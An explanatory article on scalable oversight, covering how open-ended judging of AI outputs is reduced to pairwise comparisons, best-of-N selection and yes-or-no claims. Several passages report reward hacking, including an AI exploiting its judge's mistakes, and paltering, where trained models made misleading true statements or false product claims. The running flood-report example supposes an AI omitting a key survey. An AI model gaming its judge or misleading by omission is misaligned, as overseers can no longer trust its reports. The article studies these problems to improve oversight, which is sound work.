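# Replacing open-ended judging of AI outputs with choices and yes-or-no claims

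## What it means to turn open-ended judging into choices or yes-or-no questions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write reports, programs and research plans that run to many pages. In open-ended judging, a person or another AI model assesses such an output as a whole, with no list of answers to choose from. This takes time, and it goes wrong when the judge knows less than the system that produced the work. A common remedy is to ask the judge either which of two or more outputs is best or whether a single statement in an output is true. Replacing the open question with one of these narrower questions is called a reduction. Supporters of reductions hold that a weak judge can answer narrow questions reliably where the open one is too hard, while critics reply that reductions only move the difficulty elsewhere.

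### A report the judge cannot check

The difficulty of open-ended judging depends on the task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success and answers that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people recognise a photograph of a bus at once, though hardly anyone could write down the criteria they use. Fuzzy tasks are hard to judge when people make systematic errors, because asking more people does not remove those errors. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of an AI that writes a big report on public policy for people who do not understand the science behind it.

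Suppose a town must choose between two flood defences, a wall along the riverfront and a storage basin upstream. The council asks an AI for advice and receives a 1,500-word report that recommends the wall. Every fact in the report is true, including the costs, the heights of past floods and the number of houses behind each defence. But the report omits a survey showing that the ground under the wall's site is unstable. The official judging the report is not an engineer and does not know the survey exists, so she finds nothing wrong even after reading the whole report carefully.

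An engineer who had the survey would reject the recommendation. Researchers studying judges would treat the engineer's verdict as ground truth, the correct answer to which they compare everyone else's. Ground truth can also come from an answer key or a program that runs tests.

Omissions of this kind are common in real advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) evaluated AI systems' recommendations on real cases that physicians had sent to specialists for an opinion. Following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

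### Sandwiching

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Experiments on it are difficult because nobody can tell whether the judge got the answer right if the AI already knows as much as anyone.

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgments, with whatever help the researchers can devise. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model whose training text included a lot about symptoms and remedies. Health advice has no exact signal to learn from, like the win or loss for a program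 that plays the board game Go, and people who know little medicine cannot easily supply one.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they are confident that it performs well. The experts then mark the result. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and run the experiment again. For the flood report, the official would work in the inner loop and the engineer would mark the result only at the end.

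Their first trial simplified the setup in two ways. Participants could chat with the model but could not retrain it, and the questions were multiple-choice, so an answer key could replace the experts. Half of the trial used MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects, and half used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question. Working alone, participants answered 57.2% of the exam questions and 48.6% of the story questions correctly. With the model's help, they reached 75.4% and 76.8%, about ten points above the model's own best results. Published estimates for experts are 90% and 93.5%.

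So a non-expert with an unreliable assistant can beat both the assistant and the unaided non-expert. We can conclude less about the official's position. The researchers revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody supervising a real system can count on. Confidence was also a poor guide. On the exam questions where the group's combined vote reached the highest confidence level, the vote was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues themselves call unambiguous multiple-choice questions a "relatively unrealistic" setting, and the official does not get four recommendations with one certain to be correct.

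Multiple choice has stayed popular because using an answer key takes little effort and repeatable sandwiching tasks are hard to devise. Michael describes the usual substitute in debate experiments, where AI systems argue before a weaker judge. A judge who cannot see a story plays the non-expert, and someone who has read it plays the expert. Most of the existing evidence also comes from laboratory experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Developers have long used simple comparisons, however, training models on people's choices between pairs of answers.

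### Three narrower questions

In a pairwise comparison, a judge decides which of two candidates is better, where each candidate is a complete output. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared deliverables from AI systems with deliverables from human professionals, without being told which was which. In training, by contrast, the model itself usually writes both candidates. The judge can also be a model. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Gemini model for the same kind of comparison, and it agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 cases, too few to estimate the agreement rate precisely. In the flood case, the official would receive a second report along with the first and say which is better. The question doesn't mention the survey, but a second report that cited it would bring it to her attention.

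Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and keeping the one the judge ranks highest. It works because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so each run produces a different output. The AI supplies every option, and the judge can either compare the candidates with one another or rate each one alone, which is called pointwise scoring. Bowman and colleagues used pointwise scores in one experimental condition. They had the model write out its reasoning twenty times for each question, scored each version with a preference model (a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer), and let the original model answer from the top-scoring version. Accuracy on the story questions was 66.9%, against 59.2% when the model answered directly. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting the best version, because the direct answers involved no written reasoning. In the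 town example, the AI would write twenty reports, and the official would choose which one should go to the council.

The remaining reduction splits the output into claims, short statements that a judge can mark true or false one at a time. Participants in the Bowman experiment came up with a version of this themselves. They asked the model about each of the four answers as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the chat each time, and found it easier to spot inconsistent reasoning. With a long report, a person or a model first has to extract the claims. The official might then receive forty claims, such as the height of one flood or the wall's cost per metre, and correctly mark them all true.

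The yes-or-no questions can also come from outside the output, from a list of criteria for the task called a rubric. Wu and colleagues built theirs from 4,249 possible medical actions, which a panel of 29 physicians rated for benefit and harm. A rubric can expose an omission because it names things that a good answer should contain. For example, a flood rubric could include a question about whether the report discusses ground conditions at both sites, if its writer knew enough to add it.

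The source of the options and criteria matters even in experiments that start from open-ended work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studied non-experts who wanted a specification for a website. An AI broke the job into small decisions and wrote a question for each, and the user picked or ranked the options, or answered "don't know". The researchers then scored the finished document by the share of required features it contained. With GPT-5 writing the document, the score was 0.670, against 0.503 after ordinary free-form conversation. Most of the users were simulated by another model. The AI also wrote the options, and the list of required features came from a hidden reference document describing what the user was supposed to want, a kind of document the town does not have.

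### Two tests of whether the judgment survives

"Preserving the original judgment" could mean that a judge who does well on the narrow question should also do well on the open one. Researchers can check this by giving the same judges both forms of the question about the same outputs, marking both against ground truth, and seeing whether the judges who score higher on one also score higher on the other. The underlying idea is what psychologists call convergent validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test's results correlate with those of tests for similar things. In an example from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), if two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should also do so on the other.

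Correlated scores don't show that an official makes the same mistakes in both forms. Suppose the official judges 100 reports in each form and gets 80 right in each. Her 20 mistakes could be on the same reports both times or on different ones, and the totals would be the same. Across a group of officials, scores could also correlate because careful readers did better than careless ones at both tasks, even if every official missed the survey.

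A second test is therefore whether the mistakes that fool the open-ended judge can still be detected after the reduction. If the official prefers the faulty report to a sound one, a researcher who knows the ground truth can count the mistake. But a mistake can also go undetected, as when the flood report gets a perfect mark for forty true claims while its recommendation still puts the wall on unstable ground. Measurement theory has a related term, content validity, for whether a test covers every important aspect of what it is meant to measure.

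Changing the format can also replace old errors with new ones. The Joules-to-GDP comparison balanced the positions of the two candidates to guard against judges favouring whichever comes first or second, a mistake they can't make when reading a single report. Style created a similar risk in GDPval, where habits such as frequent dashes or first-person phrasing may have let the experts guess which company's model had written a document.

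The two tests can disagree. Whether skill carries over is useful to know when choosing judges. What happens to the errors matters more when deciding whether to trust a recommendation about a flood wall, because a single systematic blind spot can decide the outcome no matter how good the average is.

Both tests need ground truth, which is scarcest for the tasks that make reductions attractive. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming and logic puzzles because a computer can check the answers, and they leave it as a hypothesis that their findings extend to fuzzier tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is a task that experts find easy to judge and others do not, as in sandwiching. The other is research that people completed after the model's training data ends, so the results exist but the model has not seen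 them. They also say that decomposition (splitting a question into parts) must make each part easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question whether this holds for the research tasks they care about.

### Measuring with a verdict and training on it

Researchers can use a judge's verdicts to measure how good the reports an AI has already written are. If they know from a test set how often the judge errs, and in which direction, they can allow for those errors.

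The same verdict can also serve as a reward in training. The AI then changes to earn more favourable verdicts, and it can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

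*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such training in a simulated shop. Two small Llama models learned from feedback on user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. Paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead, also became more frequent. The flood report would count as paltering if the AI had left out the survey to make its case look stronger. The models are old and small, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems.

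A judge's accuracy can therefore be the wrong thing to measure when the verdict will become a reward. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show this with a judge who believes whatever the AI says. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the credulous judge would be right more than 90% of the time too, without supervising anything. They propose measuring the advantage of honesty instead:

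agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and *p*(false) is the same for the false answer. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, and the AI does better by arguing for the true answer. For the credulous judge, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

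If the AI's reward for the flood report is the share of its claims that are true, a report that discloses the survey and one that omits it can both earn full marks, because both can consist entirely of true statements. Training then gives the AI no reason to mention the survey.

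## The case for comparing two outputs

Supporters of pairwise comparison hold that people judge more reliably when they compare two things than when they rate one on its own. The official with the flood report may not know what mark out of ten it deserves, but she can probably say which of two reports she would rather send to the council. Psychologists used such comparisons a century ago, and AI developers have since based much of their training on them.

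### From handwriting to language models

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two samples several times will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. The closer the samples are in quality, the more evenly the choices split, so the split shows how far apart they are.

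Thurstone defined his scale so that the quality a judge perceives in a sample varies around an average in a bell curve. If all the curves are equally wide, the distance between two samples is

S1 − S2 = 1.414 × x

Here x is the share of judgments favouring sample 1, converted to standard deviations on a bell curve. If sample 1 wins 76% of the time, x is about 0.71 and the samples lie one unit apart. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling", because the curves may differ in width. His *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes two unequal gaps in quality that both produce a 71% preference, because judges' impressions vary more for some samples than for others.

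Ninety years later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train programs on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. The researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors needed three to five seconds per choice. The robot learned its backflip from 900 choices, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

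Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train language models. Judges preferred summaries from the smaller of these models to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries, which accounted for some of their advantage.

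The recipe is still in use. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) calls it the standard approach to making language models follow human preferences. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) applies it to the reasoning that models write out before answering, to avoid relying on separate scores for each piece of reasoning. The pairs also no longer have to come from just two samples. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses training pairs that match the best of N candidates with the worst or with a random one.

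### How choices become a reward

Training begins with a model writing two candidates for the same task. A judge picks one, and the developers repeat this for thousands of pairs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give any candidate a number called its reward, with higher numbers for candidates that judges prefer. Finally, they either train the original model to write candidates that get high rewards or leave it unchanged and use the rewards for best-of-N.

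The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two candidates. If draft A of the flood report has a reward of 2 and draft B has a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

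The developers train the reward model to minimise its average penalty across the judges' choices. The penalty for each choice is −log of the probability that the formula gave to the candidate the judge picked. It is 0.31 if the picked candidate's reward was one point higher than the other's, and 1.31 if it was one point lower. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human judges occasionally make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

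Ranking outputs correctly is enough for some uses but not for others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every candidate correctly is optimal for picking the best of N candidates. In training, however, the same reward model can do worse than a less accurate one.

### Why comparing may be easier

One argument for comparison is that judges need no shared scale. A strict official may give a report five out of ten where a lenient one gives it seven, but they can still agree on which of two reports is better. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, review the use of pairwise comparison in marking school work. Across 16 exercises, its reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, which is higher than essay marking usually achieves. But judges in these exercises look at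 each essay many times, while an ordinary marker reads it once or twice, which could account for much of the difference.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both kinds of question in seven experiments, each with 100 online workers. About half of the tasks in each experiment asked for numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and the rest asked which of two numbers was larger. They then turned the numerical answers into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both kinds of task.

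| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven experiments and took less time, partly because one choice replaced two numbers. The gain was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a report. Taglines had no correct answers, so the error there is the rate at which workers disagreed. A choice also contains less information than a number, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where a small trial shows that the errors are low enough to make up for this.

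Supporters also argue that the differences between two texts show a judge where to look. If one draft puts the cost of the storage basin at £4 million and the other at £9 million, the official knows which figure to check. The psychologist Donald Laming claimed that every judgment is a comparison, if only with something the judge remembers. On that view, a second draft only replaces a vague memory with a definite text. Kelly and colleagues point out that Laming also thought people were poor at both kinds of judgment. A judge also cannot take in two long reports at once. She may half forget the first by the end of the second and fall back on her internal standard.

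Comparing also helps when the difference between two outputs is small. Two drafts that both deserve a seven get the same score even if one is slightly better. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had AI judges score answers from 1 to 9. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs, and a small Llama model did so in 35%. Whole-number scores caused some of these ties. A model assigns a probability to every possible score, and when the researchers averaged the scores weighted by those probabilities, GPT-4o's averages favoured the better answer in 72% of the tied cases.

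Finally, comparison requires no reference answer or rubric. Teachers can often recognise good writing without being able to define it, and supporters of comparison say a rubric replaces the teachers' expertise with somebody else's attempt at a definition. This matters most for tasks where quality is hard to define. Kelly and colleagues note a drawback: nobody can explain to a disappointed student why she got her grade.

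The strongest evidence against the psychological claim comes from exam boards. In *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, Gill (2022) took 20 sets of comparisons between exam scripts and checked how well each verdict matched the students' results on their other papers. He also checked the verdicts implied by the original marks, counting the script with more marks as the winner. The verdicts based on marks matched the other results better in 16 of the 20 sets. Examiners may have rewarded different skills when they compared scripts, or their single comparisons may have been worse. Gill concludes that the method works because it pools many quick decisions, not because comparing brings out better judgment.

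Pooling is easy in training, where thousands of choices feed one reward model. It helps less when an official compares two reports once. With AI judges, any advantage from comparing depends on the model. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative assessments of school writing, claims in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that AI systems share the human preference for comparing. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the better answer 90.5% of the time when it compared answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. The small Llama model did better with separate scores (79.3%) than with comparisons (74.2%).

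### Two drafts that both omit the survey

Suppose officials compare two drafts of the flood report. Draft A is well organised and draft B rambles, but both recommend the wall and leave out the survey. The officials prefer A 73% of the time. Rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B fit these choices, and so do −8 and −9, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards. More comparisons of the two drafts would not determine which pair to use. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes the usual ways of fixing the numbers, such as making all the rewards sum to zero, but these conventions do not show whether any draft is good enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model as an "absolute measurement device".

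The official would miss the omission under almost any form of question. The engineer would reject both drafts, but if someone asks her only which is better, she has to pick A, and the data won't show that she objected to both.

Defenders can reply that this often does no harm. Adding the same constant to every reward for a task leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so training still pushes the model towards the better ones. The lost information matters when someone has to decide whether to use the winner at all, and defenders have proposed several remedies for that case.

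The simplest fix is to give judges more options. Judges in the robot experiments could call two clips equally good or say they could not compare them. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which brings the clips' rewards closer together but would do the same for two equally bad clips. They dropped the pairs that people could not compare. Judges need an option that means rejecting both clips, and the data has to keep those rejections. *DPO Unchained* (2025) makes the related point that declining to choose between two options differs from rejecting both.

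Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build rejection into the formula. The judge can choose draft A, draft B or neither, and "neither" always has a reward of 0. The probability of choosing A becomes

P(A) = exp(rA) / (1 + exp(rA) + exp(rB))

If the engineer's choices imply rewards of −2 for A and −3 for B, she picks A about 11% of the time, B about 4% and neither about 84%. When she does pick a draft, she picks A 73% of the time, so A still ranks above B. A reward below zero now also means that she would usually reject the draft. In an experiment with film-review text, Rho and Lee used such a reward model to withhold weak outputs, which let through 70% fewer unacceptable ones. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had also let judges mark both answers as invalid, but its makers removed those pairs before training.

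An anchor, an output of known quality, can serve the same purpose. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A positive reward then meant a summary was better than the average human one, though not necessarily good. Exam boards similarly compare this year's scripts with scripts from an earlier year. For the flood report, an anchor that discussed the survey would expose the omission in both drafts, but somebody who knew about the survey would have to write it.

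The remaining option is to ask separately whether the winner is acceptable. Stiennon and colleagues collected ratings on a seven-point scale alongside their comparisons, and their larger trained model earned the top mark for 45% of its summaries, against 23% for the human-written ones. Asking whether the winner is acceptable brings back the judgment that comparison was supposed to avoid, though only as a coarse yes or no. It helps the engineer, who can now reject the winner, but the official would accept draft A.

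### From pairs to a ranking

Comparing more than two candidates requires a rule for combining the judge's choices. A knockout needs the fewest comparisons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares the winner so far with each remaining candidate in turn. Twenty flood reports need only 19 comparisons, but a single wrong choice can eliminate the best report. If there are four drafts and the judge prefers the best to each of the others 73% of the time, the best draft has a 39% chance of winning when it comes first, because it must win three comparisons, and a 73% chance when it comes last, because it must win only one.

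Pairwise Borda counting compares every candidate with every other and ranks them by number of wins. One mistaken comparison changes a candidate's total by only one win, but ranking twenty reports takes 190 comparisons. According to *Comparative Judgement*, from the British exam board AQA, the comparisons take too much time and too many resources for marking exams on a large scale.

Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards also produces a ranking, and can do so without a verdict on every pair. *Fortytwo* (2025) uses this method to combine the verdicts of AI models that judge one another's answers. A chain of comparisons must still connect all the candidates because, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, rewards are comparable only between items that the data links. If judges compare flood reports only with flood reports and school budgets only with school budgets, rewards of 3 for a flood report and 2 for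 a budget don't show which is better.

All these rules work best when preferences are transitive, meaning a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An official might instead prefer A to B for its clarity, B to C for its treatment of costs, and C to A because it is shorter. Borda counting then gives each draft one win, and in a knockout the draft that enters last always wins.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for occasional reversals but makes a stricter assumption about how often they happen. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the two score differences of 1 add up to 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no single score per draft can explain the choices. Thurstone, in *The Measurement of Value*, counted such checks of internal consistency among the strengths of his own method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*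 (2026) lists the model's assumptions as including a single score per draft, transitivity, and no differences between individual judges, and says real preferences often violate them.

Judges can agree with each other and still reward the wrong qualities. Kelly and colleagues describe an exercise in which students and teachers each compared pieces of work about a chemistry experiment. The two groups' scales were almost equally reliable (0.893 for the students and 0.874 for the teachers), but the students had rewarded recall of facts while the teachers had rewarded scientific explanation. Similarly, officials who had never seen the survey could agree just as closely on a ranking of flood reports and still be judging the wrong thing.

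## The case for generating many candidates and picking one

An official can carefully compare only a few drafts of the flood report, but an AI can easily write a hundred. Supporters of best-of-N argue that generating many drafts turns a hard writing task into an easier selection task. Suppose an AI writes a sound report one time in twenty. A town that asks for one report will probably get a bad one. If the town asks for 100 independently written reports, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound, and the town then has to find it.

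### How the procedure works

The model gets the same task N times and writes each candidate without seeing the others. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At zero the model always takes the most probable next word and would keep writing the same report, so best-of-N needs a higher setting. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) writes the rule for picking the winner as

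ŷ = arg max r(x, yᵢ)

Here x is the task, y₁ to y_N are the candidates, and r(x, yᵢ) is the score of candidate i. "Arg max" picks the candidate with the highest score. Versions of the method differ mainly in where the score comes from.

### Voting, and voting on free-form text

The simplest selector is a majority vote, also called self-consistency. If ten attempts at a mathematics problem end in 42 six times, 36 three times and 40 once, the vote returns 42. Nobody assesses the quality of any attempt. The method assumes that an answer is more likely to be right if several lines of reasoning lead to it.

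A program can count votes only if it can extract the answers and match them, as *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) points out. It can't do this with twenty flood reports that are all worded differently. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) instead put all the candidates into one prompt and asked the model to pick the one most consistent with the rest. In one of their examples, the candidates were lists of names, no two of which matched, and the model chose the list whose names came up most often in the others.

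When Google's PaLM 2-L model wrote eight candidate answers and selected one, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary vote scored 90.4%, and a single answer at temperature zero scored 85.7%. The method also helped where an ordinary vote was impossible. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness with open-ended questions, a grading model rated 67.7% of the selected answers truthful, against 62.1% of single answers. The gain was smaller for summaries of long government reports, where a score for word overlap with an expert's summary rose from 38.8 to 40.2. Selecting the most detailed summary, rather than the one that agreed most with the others, raised the score to 42.4.

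Chen and colleagues had a model pick the candidate that agreed most with the others, because they expected it to judge agreement more easily than quality. On mathematics problems, the model's selections matched those of an ordinary vote more often than they matched the correct answer. Shuffling the candidates hardly changed the results. Increasing the number of candidates from eight to sixteen lowered accuracy on GSM8K, perhaps because the model counts less accurately in a long prompt.

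Researchers still use the method. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) applies it to free-form answers. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) offer a substitute that needs less computation and compares numerical summaries of the candidates. It beat both kinds of voting on average across eleven tests.

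### Verifiers

A judge or program that checks whether candidates are correct is usually called a verifier. Because it judges each candidate separately, it can pick out a correct answer that appears only once, which a vote cannot do.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that even the largest language models of the time did poorly on. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained one model to write solutions and another, the verifier, to recognise correct ones. According to OpenAI, the first model wrote all of the verifier's training examples, which exposed the verifier to the kinds of mistakes it would later have to catch. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. Adding training data improved accuracy faster with this method than with training the first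 model directly on the data.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows that a trained verifier can improve on a majority vote. The test used Countdown, a number puzzle, with 32 candidates per puzzle. On puzzles with both correct and incorrect candidates, the majority vote picked a wrong one 24.7% of the time and the verifier 3.1% of the time.

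Developers can also skip the training and ask an existing language model whether each candidate is correct. *Generative Verifiers* combines the two approaches by training a verifier to write out its reasoning before it gives a score.

### Coverage and the generation-verification gap

A wrong final answer can mean that the AI never produced a right one or that the judge failed to pick it. To separate these failures, let yᵢⱼ equal 1 if candidate j for task i is correct and 0 if it is not. With n tasks and K candidates for each,

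coverage = (number of tasks i with yᵢⱼ = 1 for at least one j) / n

success rate = (number of tasks i with yᵢⱼ = 1 for the selected j) / n

generation-verification gap = coverage − success rate

Coverage, also called pass@K, depends only on the AI's candidates and is the highest accuracy any judge could achieve by selecting among them. The gap between coverage and the judge's actual accuracy is zero if the judge picks a correct candidate whenever there is one.

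Researchers can also estimate coverage for smaller samples than the one they drew. If C of N candidates are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from N. If the AI writes twenty flood reports and two are sound, an official who receives five at random has a 45% chance of getting a sound one.

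*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, using up to 10,000 samples per problem. For most models, each tenfold increase in samples added a similar amount to coverage until it neared 100%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of faults in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one by GPT-4o, at under a third of the price.

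Software comes with tests that pick out the working programs, so higher coverage meant more solved problems. On a set of harder mathematics problems, which lack such tests, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. The success rate of the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so the gap widened from 42 points to 57. A correct answer that appears a few times in 10,000 cannot win a vote, and selecting by reward model score did not pick it out in these tests either. Brown and colleagues also read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, which suggests that a better verifier would have sound reasoning to detect.

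The gap varies widely among more recent systems. *PANINI-DR* (2026) tested a research agent, an AI that finds documents and answers from them, on 150 questions. One run answered 61.3% correctly and a vote over eight runs answered 64.7%, while coverage was 70.0%, so a better judge could gain only about five points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents built predictive models. Picking the attempt that scored best on one set of data worked almost as well as picking with the final test data, because a program could measure quality directly.

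*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) asked AI systems to develop laboratory protocols for copying DNA. It reports results for several attempts because a scientist can compare candidate protocols before acting on one. The strongest system, Astra, solved 36 of 50 tasks at least once in ten attempts. Opus did better than Sol on single attempts, but in ten attempts Sol solved 33 tasks and Opus solved 29. The system that does best with one attempt may therefore not be the best choice for generating a set of candidates.

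### Combining weak verifiers

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the gap with existing verifiers instead of building a better one. They used a method called Weaver to combine the verdicts of 33 reward models and AI judges, all of them unreliable.

Some verifiers are much better than others, so averaging their verdicts is not enough. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree, because the alternative is to test them on thousands of answers that people have already marked, and those are expensive.

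It first puts all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns each into a yes or a no. It then drops verifiers whose share of yes votes is far from the share of candidates that are correct. A verifier that approves almost everything is no help when half the candidates are wrong.

The next step estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose half the candidates are correct and each of three verifiers errs equally often on correct and incorrect ones. Verifier A agrees with B 58% of the time and with C 58% of the time, while B and C agree 52% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, accuracies of 90% for A and 60% for B and C produce exactly these rates. Accuracies of 10% for A and 40% for B and C would produce the same rates, so the method has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance.

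Weaver then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a candidate is correct:

P(correct | votes) = P(correct) × P(vote 1 | correct) × … × P(vote m | correct) / P(votes)

If verifier A approves a flood report and verifiers B and C reject it, a majority vote would reject it. Weaver gives the report an 80% chance of being correct, because A's approval outweighs the rejections from two verifiers that are barely better than chance. Weaver then picks the candidate with the highest probability.

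The tests used one set of competition math problems and three sets of specialist exam questions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) wrote 100 candidates for each question. The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and only small verifiers. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets.

| Method | 70-billion model | 8-billion model |
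|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 68.4% | 47.2% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 57.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 70.0% |
| Coverage | 91.9% | 97.4% |

For the larger model, Weaver shrank the gap from 19.7 points under majority voting to 4.2. Its score slightly exceeded the 86.7% that OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained specifically for reasoning, achieved with one attempt. A plain average of ten highly rated reward models reached only 69.1%. Adding different verifier models improved results by five or six points on average, compared with about one point for asking the same model for more scores.

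For the smaller model, the gap fell by about a third, from 40.2 points to 27.4. Part of the remaining gap may come from the question format rather than the verifiers. The three exam sets are multiple-choice, and 100 blind guesses at a question with four options will almost always include the right one. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest exam set, the smaller model had higher coverage than the larger one (95.2% against 81.0%) even though its first answers were much worse. Many of its "correct" candidates were probably lucky guesses, with nothing in the reasoning for a verifier to recognise.

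Weaver still needs some marked answers, to estimate how many candidates are correct and to set the cut-off between yes and no. In one comparison, average accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed cut-off, 84.5% with marked answers for 1% of the questions, and 87.5% with 5%. Marking more than 5% did not raise accuracy further. Marking exam questions takes little work, since 1% is five to ten questions. For flood reports, an engineer would have to assess many candidates in full to provide the same information.

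### Why supporters think selection suits oversight

With best-of-N, the AI system under supervision writes the options, whereas in the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, the people who wrote the test did. A judge who compares twenty flood reports is choosing among reports the AI would have sent to the council, so her verdicts are evidence about that system.

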